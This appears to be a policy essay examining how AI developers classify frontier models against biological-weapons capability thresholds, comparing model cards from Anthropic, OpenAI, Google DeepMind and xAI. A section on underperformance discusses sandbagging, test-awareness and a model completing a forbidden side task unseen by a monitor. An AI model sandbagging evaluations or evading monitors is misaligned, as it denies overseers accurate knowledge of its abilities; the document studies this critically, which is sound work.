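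The argument also depends on the safeguards working, because Larkfield could delay the release until it has better evidence. The AI Lab Watch post notes that ChatGPT agent was the first model for which OpenAI based its case for safety on safeguards and not just on a lack of dangerous abilities. OpenAI reported that training prevented bad answers to 88% and 97% of requests in two test sets, and that its monitor scored 84% on another. At the lower figures, about 2% of such requests would get past both defences if they failed independently (0.12 × 0.16). But a skilled attacker may find a method that defeats both, and the post calls this the weakest part of OpenAI's case. Anthropic's testers also found a few potentially effective ways round its filters, which the company then fixed.

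### Can "cannot rule out" ever be wrong?

Critics can object that no evidence would contradict a precautionary classification, because "we cannot rule it out" is a statement about what the developer knows rather than what the model can do. If novices fail in a trial, the trial may have been too short, and if the model fails a test, better prompting might have helped. Anthropic named an acceptable level of uplift and measured a result below it, but still did not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

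A developer can later replace a precautionary classification with a definite answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) states that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think did not reach the critical capability level. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Opus 4 if the model turned out not to need them.

Google's reversal is only a partial answer, though, because the company published its conclusion without its analysis. It had also changed its definitions in September, and Google DeepMind (2025) said this sharpened them to identify the most critical threats. The old threshold concerned significant help with scientific protocols that could lead to mass casualties. The new one requires that the help result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold under the new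 rules, although it beat Deep Think on some laboratory questions and did about as well on VCT. Google attributes this to a framework that better reflects real-world harm. It also considered early results from a laboratory trial, apparently the one with 153 novices. Google may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from the new wording.

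A related complaint is that readers can learn little about the actual risk from the label. OpenAI called GPT-5 High when it was only near the threshold, and would have used the same label for a model far above it. If Larkfield acts whenever it thinks the chance of danger exceeds 2%, readers of its announcement can't tell whether it believes the chance is 3% or 70%.

Developers can reply that the classification is meant to determine which safeguards a model gets, and that readers can find the evidence in the rest of the card. This reply is stronger for Anthropic than for Google, because Anthropic's card gave a threshold for most of its tests. Ho and Berg criticized the companies' tests but still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They also note that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities, since safeguards cause friction. That makes a company's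 statement that its model may be dangerous somewhat more believable than a statement that it is safe.

A precautionary classification may also weaken a developer's incentive to find out whether its model has reached the threshold. Once Larkfield has paid for its safeguards, an expensive laboratory trial can at best allow it to remove them, and a bad result would be embarrassing. Anthropic still helped to sponsor a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum after activating ASL-3. A developer could guard against this weaker incentive by stating, when it makes the classification, what evidence would change its mind and when it expects to have it.

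### How the wording changed in 2026

Google has a formal category for uncertain cases. If it cannot exclude that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), after allowing a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, it designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly.

OpenAI has gradually moved towards firmer language. In the card for *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a 2026 model, OpenAI still wrote that it was "treating" the model as High. This was the first Instant model it had treated as High for biology, so the classification was no longer limited to its most powerful systems. OpenAI used the same verb for GPT-5.6 and changed to "determined" with GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

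OpenAI's framework requires the same safeguards under either wording. But a determination is a claim about the model itself, and good evidence could contradict it, such as a large trial in which novices made no more progress with GPT-6.2 than with the tools of 2021. The rise in VCT scores from about 41% for GPT-5 to about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra makes the firmer wording more plausible, but in 2025 OpenAI did not regard scores well above the experts' as definitive evidence. A determination therefore needs an explanation of what evidence, beyond higher scores, has settled the question.

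## How do developers justify saying the next threshold has not been reached?

Once a developer treats its best model as able to help novices with known weapons, the upper threshold, for help with new weapons, matters most. During 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 and its successors, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, fell short of CB-2. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology, but not Critical. These conclusions are harder to support than a precautionary classification, which requires only doubt about a model, because the developer has to give reasons for thinking that a very capable model still lacks something. Both companies relied heavily on specialists who worked with the models and judged the results.

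### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 is open to everyone, but filters pass requests for advanced biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but lacks some of those filters, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, which seems to conflict with its statement that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

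Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, and that it may already replace top specialists in a few areas. This is compatible with saying the model has not reached CB-2, because CB-2 requires a model to replace leading experts from start to finish, not just help them. For example, if a team needs rare expertise at five stages and a model can supply it at two, the model helps significantly, but the team still can't finish without specialists for the other three.

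This answer depends on wording that Anthropic had adopted two weeks earlier, and Mythos 5 would plausibly have crossed the threshold as previously worded. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for new weapons among the changes to its policy.

#### The evidence for and against

The result that pointed most clearly towards CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts rated two of the generalists' plans above all three specialists' plans on both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to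 95 working days to produce without AI.

Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is possible, but there were only six teams, and if all six were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Every team also had Mythos 5, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it.

Anthropic gives weight to two other results. In one test, models had to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble correctly. Mythos 5 did best, and it stayed accurate when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data that made earlier models worse. Specialists who questioned Mythos 5 at length called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant.

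The same specialists supplied most of the evidence that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. They found that it reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced new ideas. It tended to propose elaborate designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and to continue with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Its first plans were often too optimistic, and reviewers repeatedly had to make it revise or retract them.

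In a separate exercise, five teams of three worked on scenarios for a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced chatbot user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic also discounts good results from short, well-defined tests because it has seen models do less well in ordinary work, especially software engineering. This adjustment is reasonable, but nobody has measured how large it should be for biology. Anthropic also could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory. It treats this as a limitation of the case that the model has reached CB-2, but an untested design might also work better than reviewers expected.

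Anthropic argues that its model has not reached the next threshold because the model's ideas are weak and its strategic judgement is poor. It does not rely on the model's habits of inventing citations and losing track of instructions, because it expects that better software and prompting would largely cure them. A competent team could make up for some of the poor judgement by rejecting bad plans, but a team without a leading specialist would find it harder to make up for the weak ideas.

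#### Who has to prove what

Anthropic handles uncertainty differently at its two thresholds. It says it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". It places the model "near the border" of CB-2, where the same default would probably require treating the model as having crossed. Anthropic instead makes its best judgement, which it calls much less clear than for earlier models.

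For most users this made little difference, because Anthropic restricted Fable 5's advanced biology capabilities anyway. The classification may matter more for security. Anthropic kept its existing protections against theft of the model's weights, and it admits that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the unfiltered model. It rates the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

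Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary, agrees, based on the public evidence, that the model is unlikely to cross CB-2, but objects that the finding depends on too few people. Some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

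The commentary also questions a test that compares models with people at designing RNA sequences. The model could use up to a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), which cost about $50. People had two to three hours, and the commentary estimates that their time was worth two to ten times as much. The earlier card for Mythos 5 offers some evidence that a larger budget helps. That model improved on almost every measure when Anthropic gave it a larger budget and reports from eight previous attempts. The reports may explain much of the gain, but a result obtained for $50 is a poor guide to what a well-funded team could achieve.

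### Expert teams and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic ran a larger team exercise for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card. The exercise had two scenarios with 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths.

Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, a less capable model. A team of bacteriophage experts submitted the best report overall. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

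Mythos 5.2 seems to have cut the time needed for the work about sevenfold, to an estimated sixteen hours, or two working days. But a team can save thirteen days on a plan that will not work. The low feasibility grades are therefore better evidence than the time saved about whether the model has reached CB-2, which requires it to help a team succeed from start to finish.

The grades would be more informative with a comparison group. If the world's leading specialists, working without AI, also scored 3 out of 10 after 16 hours, Mythos 5.2 might be as good as they are, and the task might be too long for two days. If they usually scored 8, the model would clearly fall short. Similarly, the graders' average time estimate of 72.5 days for Mythos 5's crop plans does not show that Mythos 5 is more useful than Mythos 5.2, because the tasks were different.

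Anthropic's written findings explain the low grades better than the numbers do. Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overstated the originality of small variations on existing work. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic says was not necessarily the model's fault. A better-equipped team might avoid those software problems and score somewhat higher.

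Access to the unfiltered model is growing, which makes the threshold determination more important. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a recently expanded programme through which organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access. Anthropic also narrowed the filters on the public version, Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust.

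### GPT-6.2 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Unlike CB-2, this threshold does not require the model to replace an expert, so different evidence is relevant.

OpenAI's published results suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is close to its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in biology. Mowshowitz reads the model card as showing a small net gain on the tests for the Critical threshold and slightly lower scores on the tests for High. He doubts that the model deserves the Critical label, but he is not confident in that judgment.

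Several of the newer biology tests are exploratory. In EUREKA-Bench, for example, a model has to develop a new method for predicting properties such as a protein's stability or an enzyme's function. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy and novelty separately, on the reasoning that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. OpenAI also tests whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, to see whether it could help researchers choose which hypotheses to pursue. An outside firm tested how well the model could run a simulated laboratory, but OpenAI says it has no indicative threshold for that result yet.

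To gather evidence about new threats, OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of the model without its usual restrictions. They used short, open-ended prompts to try to draw out dangerous information that is not public. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggles to combine known concepts into new scenarios.

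This verdict is good evidence about the kind of attacker the experts were imitating, who lacks specialised knowledge and is looking for ideas. It is weaker evidence about Critical, because an expert could bring the idea and need the model only to carry it out, and would also write longer and better-informed prompts. The model's weakness at supplying ideas matters more under Anthropic's CB-2, where the model has to replace the specialist who would normally supply them.

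OpenAI has applied its highest label, Critical, to GPT-6.2 Astra in cybersecurity. It also says it is "beginning to prepare" for a model that reaches Critical in biology, and is working out four scenarios to guide its safeguards. These steps make it less likely that OpenAI is avoiding an inconvenient conclusion about biology, but they do not show that its models are below the Critical threshold there.

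### What result would have crossed the line?

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but he objects to the method, which he describes as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes". He wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

| Evidence about Mythos 5 | Level named for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 people; average above the best person | Passed the first level; one of eight attempts beat the best person's design |
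| Predicting which altered viruses assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |
| Crop-protection exercise | None | Generalists took the top two places |
| Attack-scenario exercise | None | Critical gaps in every plan |
| Questioning by specialists | None | Strong on published knowledge, weak on new ideas |

Anthropic set passing levels in advance for the two automated tests, but passing them does not trigger CB-2. It calls both tests early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has passed the virus test, so it no longer separates safer models from more dangerous ones. The average attempt at the RNA task apparently did not beat the best person, but Anthropic does not use this result to rule out CB-2. It bases its conclusion on the specialists' judgement, for which it set no passing level.

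For Mythos 5.2, the feasibility grades are the closest thing to a required score that the model failed to reach, but readers don't know whether 5 out of 10 would have been enough to reach the threshold. The published case for GPT-6.2 Astra rests largely on a comparison with GPT-6 Astra and on the two experts' verdict. Such a comparison is useful only if the developer had a good reason to place the earlier model below the threshold.

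Comparing each model with the previous one also makes it easy to miss a gradual change. Mowshowitz thinks the latest improvement is too small to have pushed Mythos 5.2 past the threshold, but he is not convinced that Anthropic's method would detect when a model does cross it. The work saved rose from 8.4 to 15 working days, an increase of 79%. Four increases of that size would multiply the work saved by about ten, even if each one looked modest compared with the one before.

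Anthropic's approach is defensible because experts can notice problems that no test designer foresaw, such as a model continuing with a plan it has identified as flawed. With only a handful of teams in an exercise, whether a model reached a fixed pass mark would also depend heavily on who took part and who did the grading. OpenAI has a further reason to withhold details, as it believes specific findings from the idea-generating exercise could draw attention to dangerous biology.

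These reasons justify using judgement, but a developer can still say beforehand what would change its mind. Larkfield, for instance, could promise to treat Heron as having reached its upper threshold if, in two exercises in a row, graders who did not know which team was which found that generalists with Heron did at least as well as leading specialists without it. OpenAI could say how many ideas its experts would have to judge both new and workable. Neither statement would tell an attacker anything useful. Larkfield's experts might still disagree about a plan, but the company could no longer decide after seeing the results that the exercise hadn't mattered.

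### Could the models be underperforming?

These conclusions also assume that the models showed their full ability in testing. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, for instance to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. Researchers call this sandbagging. It is a particular problem for claims that a model lacks an ability, because sandbagging and a real lack of ability both produce low scores.

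The possibility that a model fails on purpose can considerably weaken a rule-out argument. When Larkfield's model failed an easy test, the estimated chance that it was dangerous fell from 20% to 1.6%, because a dangerous model would fail only 2% of the time. If a dangerous model also had a 20% chance of noticing the test and failing on purpose, it would fail 21.6% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02), and the same result would lower the estimate only to about 15%.

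Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5 had deliberately underperformed. Another Claude model read 2,440 test transcripts, including 1,700 from biology tests related to CB-1, and researchers reviewed the nine it flagged. In two, a version of Mythos 5 trained not to refuse planned to hold back on a dangerous part of the task. In six more, it considered refusing but went ahead. Anthropic thinks this probably did not significantly affect its biological conclusions, because the model's work did not seem materially worse, the model usually disclosed the work's flaws, and several of the most important tests for CB-2 involved harmless biology that it had no ethical reason to resist.

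The check gives some reassurance about refusals but less about CB-2. All of its biology transcripts came from CB-1 tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that none of the evaluations it reviewed were critical to its determinations. The reviewing model also had access only to what Mythos 5 wrote, and Anthropic reports elsewhere in the card that Mythos 5 does not always state that it is aware of being tested. A model could also deliberately underperform on harmless biology to avoid restrictions.

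Anthropic expects that experts working with the model would easily notice and overcome any reluctance. That seems right when the model hesitates or gives a vague answer. It is less convincing for new ideas, because an expert cannot easily tell whether a model is withholding a better idea or has none. The weakness of the models' ideas is an important part of the case that Mythos 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra have not reached the next threshold, so both conclusions depend on the kind of evidence that sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) could most easily distort.

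However, a model that notices it is being tested does not always score lower. In one biology transcript, Mythos 5 inferred that it was probably in an evaluation and gave this as part of its reason for helping. A model that is more cautious with real users than with testers would look more dangerous in a test than it is in practice, at least when used by people who can't get around its refusals.

According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested. They may recognise tests more often, or only mention it more. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, so it also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside testing and research on the models' inner workings. Most of these are better suited to finding bad behaviour than hidden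 skill in biology, but reviews of internal use could reveal such skill if a model did better in ordinary research than in tests.

OpenAI also reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognized the biology tests and was less inclined to do well on them, which would explain why some scores fell while the simulated laboratory work improved greatly. A simpler explanation is that the update improved some skills and not others. The published results fit both explanations, and Mowshowitz says his concern comes more from a general worry about sandbagging than from the scores.

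Developers could get better evidence by changing test conditions. Anthropic can already dampen the internal signals that seem to represent a model's awareness of being tested. When it did this to Mythos 5, misbehaviour rose modestly in several categories, but the experiment did not measure biological skill. If Anthropic repeated its CB-2 tests with these signals dampened and the scores rose sharply, it would have good reason to distrust the original scores.

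A determined search for better prompts would also help. In a separate test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. The model almost never succeeded until an automated search for a better prompt raised its success rate to 9.2%. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 also reported that it had difficulty going beyond the published literature "without specialized prompting". Its apparent lack of ideas may therefore be partly due to poor prompts, and a well-resourced team would have the time and expertise to write better ones.

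## What is missing when scores are published without a threshold?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sometimes apply their thresholds loosely, but each usually says whether it places a model above or below a threshold. Other developers publish biology scores without saying this, so readers of their model cards learn how the model did on a test but not what score would have worried the company.

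### Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives results on three biology benchmarks. xAI tested both the web version that consumers use and the version that other companies build on through its programming interface (API), and removed the safeguards for these tests.

| Test | Grok 4 (API) | Grok 4 (web) | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-bench | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| VCT, text-only questions | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
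| WMDP, biology questions | 87% | 88% | Not given |

xAI calls biology its "area of highest concern" and writes that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" to making biological weapons. At OpenAI or Anthropic, a sentence like that about a particular model would come close to a determination that it had reached the lower threshold. But xAI is writing about frontier models in general, to explain why it tests biology first. Its own conclusion is that Grok 4, with its safeguards, presents a low overall risk of malicious use.

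The Grok 4 model card contains tests, expert baselines, a description of safeguards and a judgement about risk. It has no capability threshold and no statement about whether the model has reached one. In a November 2025 table comparing eight developers' cards, the Future of Life Institute listed Grok 4's framework classification for biological and chemical abilities as "None" and linked to this card.

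xAI warns that a high score on these tests means more ability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". This is correct, but it leaves readers unable to tell what the scores contributed to the low-risk judgement. xAI could have written the same conclusion if Grok 4 had scored 40% on VCT, or 95%.

The scores are also hard to compare with anyone else's. Grok 4's 71% on VCT in August 2025 is higher than the 61% that SecureBio measured for GPT-6.2 Astra more than a year later, but it would be surprising if Grok 4 were actually better at virology. xAI used only the questions without images, and it does not state which answer format it used or whether the experts' 22.1% comes from the same questions. It also does not explain why the web version scored 11 points higher than the API version on VCT but 3 points lower on BioLP-bench. Web search might account for part of the difference,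 but the card doesn't include enough information to tell.

A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covered a cheaper model in the same way. Grok 4 Fast scored 39.0% on BioLP-bench, 54.5% on VCT and 85.2% on WMDP's biology questions. xAI compared these results only with Grok 4's, which were somewhat higher, and again concluded that the risk was low. It left out the expert baselines this time, so a reader of this card alone would not learn that the model scored about two and a half times as high as virologists on VCT. Because xAI had never said whether Grok 4 was above or below a threshold, comparing the two models does not show whether Grok 4 Fast is either.

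### Does a ceiling on answers fill the gap?

xAI does have a numerical criterion, the ceiling on how many restricted questions its finished system may answer. Both cards include answer rates, and they are very low. The API version of Grok 4 answered 0.00 of a large set of harmful requests, and 0.01 when testers added a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals) to its standing instructions. If one in twenty is the limit, Grok 4 seems to pass easily, although xAI does not mention the limit in the card.

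However, these answer rates do not isolate biology. The requests cover many kinds of crime, and the card for Grok 4 Fast lists twelve categories, only one of which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A published rate of 0.00 could be anything below 0.5%. If the categories were equal in size and every failure fell in the weapons category, the system would be answering up to 6% of the weapons requests (0.5% × 12). Nothing suggests that the failures were distributed this way, but readers cannot rule it out.

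The requests also make the user's criminal intent clear, which a competent attacker would hide. For cases where intent is hidden, xAI has added filters that screen for detailed help with the critical steps in making a weapon, whatever the user's apparent motive. It reports no test of how many such questions the filters catch.

Even with perfect measurement, the ceiling would not be a capability threshold, because it does not depend on how dangerous the answers are. This matters little for people using Grok through xAI's website if xAI's safeguards are good enough. It matters more if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filters.

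To its credit, xAI responded to the scores with biological filters, which it says it deployed because of Grok 4's strong dual-use abilities. OpenAI does much the same when it treats a model as High. The practical difference may therefore appear only with the next model. OpenAI has said in advance what a model at Critical would need, but neither of xAI's cards identifies a biology result that would require more than the existing filters.

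### What other developers publish

The table by the Future of Life Institute shows a wide range of practice.

| Model | Biology results in the card | Framework classification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | Tested against the ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Treated as High |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Below the alert threshold |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Yes | None |
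| Llama 4 (Meta) | Mentions tests, without details | None |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | None | None |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | None, beyond a note that the tested version was the released one | None |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | None | None |

On this evidence, Grok 4 was the only one of the eight with scores and no classification. Three other developers said nothing specific about biology. A rule requiring a determination beside every score would not change those three developers' cards, and any developer could avoid making a determination by not publishing scores.

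The table covers models from 2025, and newer model cards may contain more. It does not include Mistral, Moonshot or Xiaomi.

Meta had a framework with thresholds when it released Llama 4. It told readers that experts had helped to test whether the model could meaningfully increase attackers' ability to use biological and other weapons, but not how the tests worked or what they found. Readers could try to infer Meta's conclusion from the release. Meta's rules barred it from releasing a model at the high risk level until the risk fell, so either Meta thought Llama 4 was below that level or it thought it had reduced the risk enough. This inference assumes that Meta followed its own rules, which a card should help readers to check.

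### Downloadable weights

The missing determination is more serious for Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 than for Grok 4, because they are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter questions and answers, close suspicious users' accounts, and fix defences that fail. These measures don't protect a downloaded copy, because anyone with the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. A low answer rate, such as xAI reports, therefore gives little reassurance about an open-weight model, and most of the case for safety has to rest on what the model is unable to do.

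A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back. Anthropic could add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution and remove them later. For a downloadable model, the equivalent precaution is to keep the weights private, which defeats the main purpose of the release. A developer planning such a release has more reason to set a threshold before testing, because it will be under pressure to explain away a bad result and will have no easy way to hedge.

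Missing scores matter less once a model's weights are released, since any laboratory can download it and run VCT. But those results would not show what the developer believed when it released the weights, or what result would have stopped the release. A better defense of the release is that another downloadable model may already offer the same help, in which case a new one adds little danger. Reflection's trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3 addressed that question directly. But this defense also relies on a threshold, measured against what attackers can already get, and a developer that uses it should state that threshold.

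### A result without a threshold at OpenAI

Scores within a developer's formal framework can also lack a threshold, as in the simulated-laboratory test of GPT-6.2 Astra by the outside firm Sequitur Research.

According to the passage of OpenAI's card that Turner quotes, the model worked in a simulation of an advanced, well-funded laboratory. It had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, which stood in for dangerous ones, and design a two-stage check of its own findings. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model designed the experiment, operated the instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, with no human guidance after the start.

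Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports that Sequitur's test found large improvements, while OpenAI's own tests did not. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have an indicative threshold for "concerning uplift" on Sequitur's test. In the card's contents, OpenAI separates the biology tests it uses to assess High and Critical from "additional informational assessments", and Sequitur's test apparently belongs to the informational group.

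The missing threshold is a particular problem here because one of the two routes to Critical in biology is to complete the laboratory work without people. No quiz can test that condition, but a simulated laboratory comes much closer. OpenAI therefore had relevant evidence of a large improvement but no agreed way to interpret it, and concluded that the model had not reached Critical.

OpenAI may still be right. The organisms were harmless, the facility was better than most attackers could hope for, and a simulation can leave out the spills and faulty reagents that ruin real experiments. A sensible threshold is also hard to set for a test nobody has run before, because the first results show whether the task is too easy or too hard. If OpenAI published only results that came with a threshold, it would probably have left out Sequitur's, and readers would know less.

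OpenAI's disclosure is better than xAI's because OpenAI admits that the threshold is missing and gives an overall determination that other evidence could contradict. It could have gone further, for example by promising to set an indicative threshold before testing its next model, or by naming a provisional one, such as completing the whole task without help in half of the runs. Without a step like this, OpenAI could call the next large improvement informational too.

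### GPT-Rosalind and genomic models

OpenAI has fitted its GPT-Rosalind series of specialised biology models into a framework written for chatbots. The series dates from April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) separates tests of useful skills from tests of dangerous ones. OpenAI reports scores for medicinal chemistry, genomics and laboratory work as measures of product quality, and interprets a second group of scores against thresholds for severe harm. The separation matters because the skills overlap. On a test of predicting how changes to a protocol affect the outcome, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for the general model it came from. Customers would see this as an improvement, but it might worry a biosecurity specialist.

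OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) keeps the same division. GPT-Rosalind-6's predecessor had extra training in biology, but GPT-Rosalind-6 is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, so comparing the two shows how misleading a score alone can be. On the test of hazardous biological knowledge, with refusals not counted as correct, Infobae gives 63.3% for Astra, compared with 78.3% for GPT-Rosalind-6. A reader with only those two numbers would conclude that the specialised model knew more, when the main difference is that it refused less often. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 was above the High level on three of four tests. OpenAI kept the High classification, so in its view a model need not exceed that level on every test.

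Evo 2, a genomic model that the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on DNA sequences instead of text. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful or generate new stretches of DNA, but it can't explain to a student why an experiment failed. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution, and made the weights public. The Arc Institute is not among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR counts.

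The usual lower threshold, which concerns help to novices, is a poor fit for genomic models such as Evo 2. A novice could do very little with a program that produces strings of genetic code, so Evo 2 would fall below High however powerful it was. The upper thresholds, which concern new weapons, are more relevant because an expert might use a genomic model to design something that does not exist in nature. Research papers on genomic models usually report many scores, such as accuracy in predicting the effects of mutations, but these are scientific results, and nobody has said which of them would be a cause for concern.

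OpenAI's tests suggest how someone might set a threshold. OpenAI asked GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to design DNA that certain proteins would bind to, and compared the results with those of Ledidi, a freely available design program. It set the threshold at winning 80% of the comparisons and reports that the model fell well short. The developer of a genomic model could run the same comparison. The baseline would be what an expert can already download, which is the relevant baseline for a model whose users are experts.

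In another of these tests, the model had to pick the one protein out of five that actually binds to a target. OpenAI chose only candidates that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, had already rated highly, so the test measured what the chatbot added to the specialised tool. A developer's conclusion about a chatbot therefore depends partly on which tools exist at the time. If someone later publishes a better genomic model, a chatbot that can operate it may become more dangerous without any change to its own weights, and perhaps neither developer will have tested the two together.

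### One table, three model cards

Suppose Larkfield tests its next model, Kestrel, and gets these results.

| Test | With Kestrel | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in failed experiments | 64% | 40% (virologists) |
| Quality of novices' written plans | 36% | 30% (novices with only the internet) |

In the scores-only version of the card, Larkfield publishes only the table. Readers learn that Kestrel beats virologists at one task and that novices who used it wrote slightly better plans. Some may cite the 64% as cause for concern while others find the 36% reassuring, and neither group can show that the other is wrong. Readers also can't tell how concerned Larkfield is about these results, or whether it has considered the question.

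Now Larkfield adds a determination: "We have concluded that Kestrel has not reached our biological capability threshold." Readers know the company's position and can hold it responsible. If a laboratory trial later shows that Kestrel doubles novices' chances of producing a virus, Larkfield will have been wrong, which would not be the case if it had published only the table. Readers can also guess that Larkfield gave more weight to the novice trial than to the fault-finding test, but they still don't know whether any result would have changed its conclusion.

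In the fullest version, Larkfield also states the rules it set before testing. A fault-finding score above 60% would require a trial with novices. If novices with the model then scored at least 1.5 times as high as novices without it, Larkfield would treat the model as having reached the threshold. The ratio was 1.2 (36 ÷ 30), so Kestrel did not reach the threshold. Readers can now check the reasoning, see how close Kestrel came, object that 1.5 is too high, and apply the same rule to the next model.

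A rough calculation shows how much a fixed threshold can change what a reader learns from the same scores and the same conclusion. Suppose a reader who has seen only the table thinks there is a 20% chance that Kestrel is really above the capability threshold. The reader also thinks that Larkfield, if not bound by a rule, would announce "not reached" for 95% of models below the threshold and 60% of models above it, because a company with a stake in the result can usually find a reason to. The announcement then lowers the reader's estimate only to about 14% (0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95)). If committing to a rule cuts the 60% to 20%, the same announcement lowers the estimate to 5%.

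The benefit depends on Larkfield having set the rule before it saw any results. A company that had seen early results of 1.2 could set a threshold of 1.5 and call it a prediction. Publishing the rule in the framework, or in the card for the previous model, would remove that doubt. A published rule can still be a bad one. Anthropic's upper limit for uplift was apparently unreachable, but outsiders noticed this only because Anthropic had published the number.

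### The case for publishing scores alone

A developer could defend publishing only scores by arguing that the science is too immature for anything more. OpenAI partly concedes this in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, where it accepts that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), thezvi wrote that formal tests in general no longer revealed much, which left Anthropic relying on judgement. If the best-documented process in the industry relies on judgement, a developer might reasonably prefer to publish its data and claim no more than it knows.

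Uncertainty is a reason to publish a tentative conclusion rather than none, and companies can already express one with the phrase "cannot rule out". OpenAI acknowledges the uncertainty but says that the stakes justify acting before the evidence is complete. xAI concluded that Grok 4's overall risk was low, even though the science is immature. That claim is harder to support than one about capability because it also depends on how well the safeguards work.

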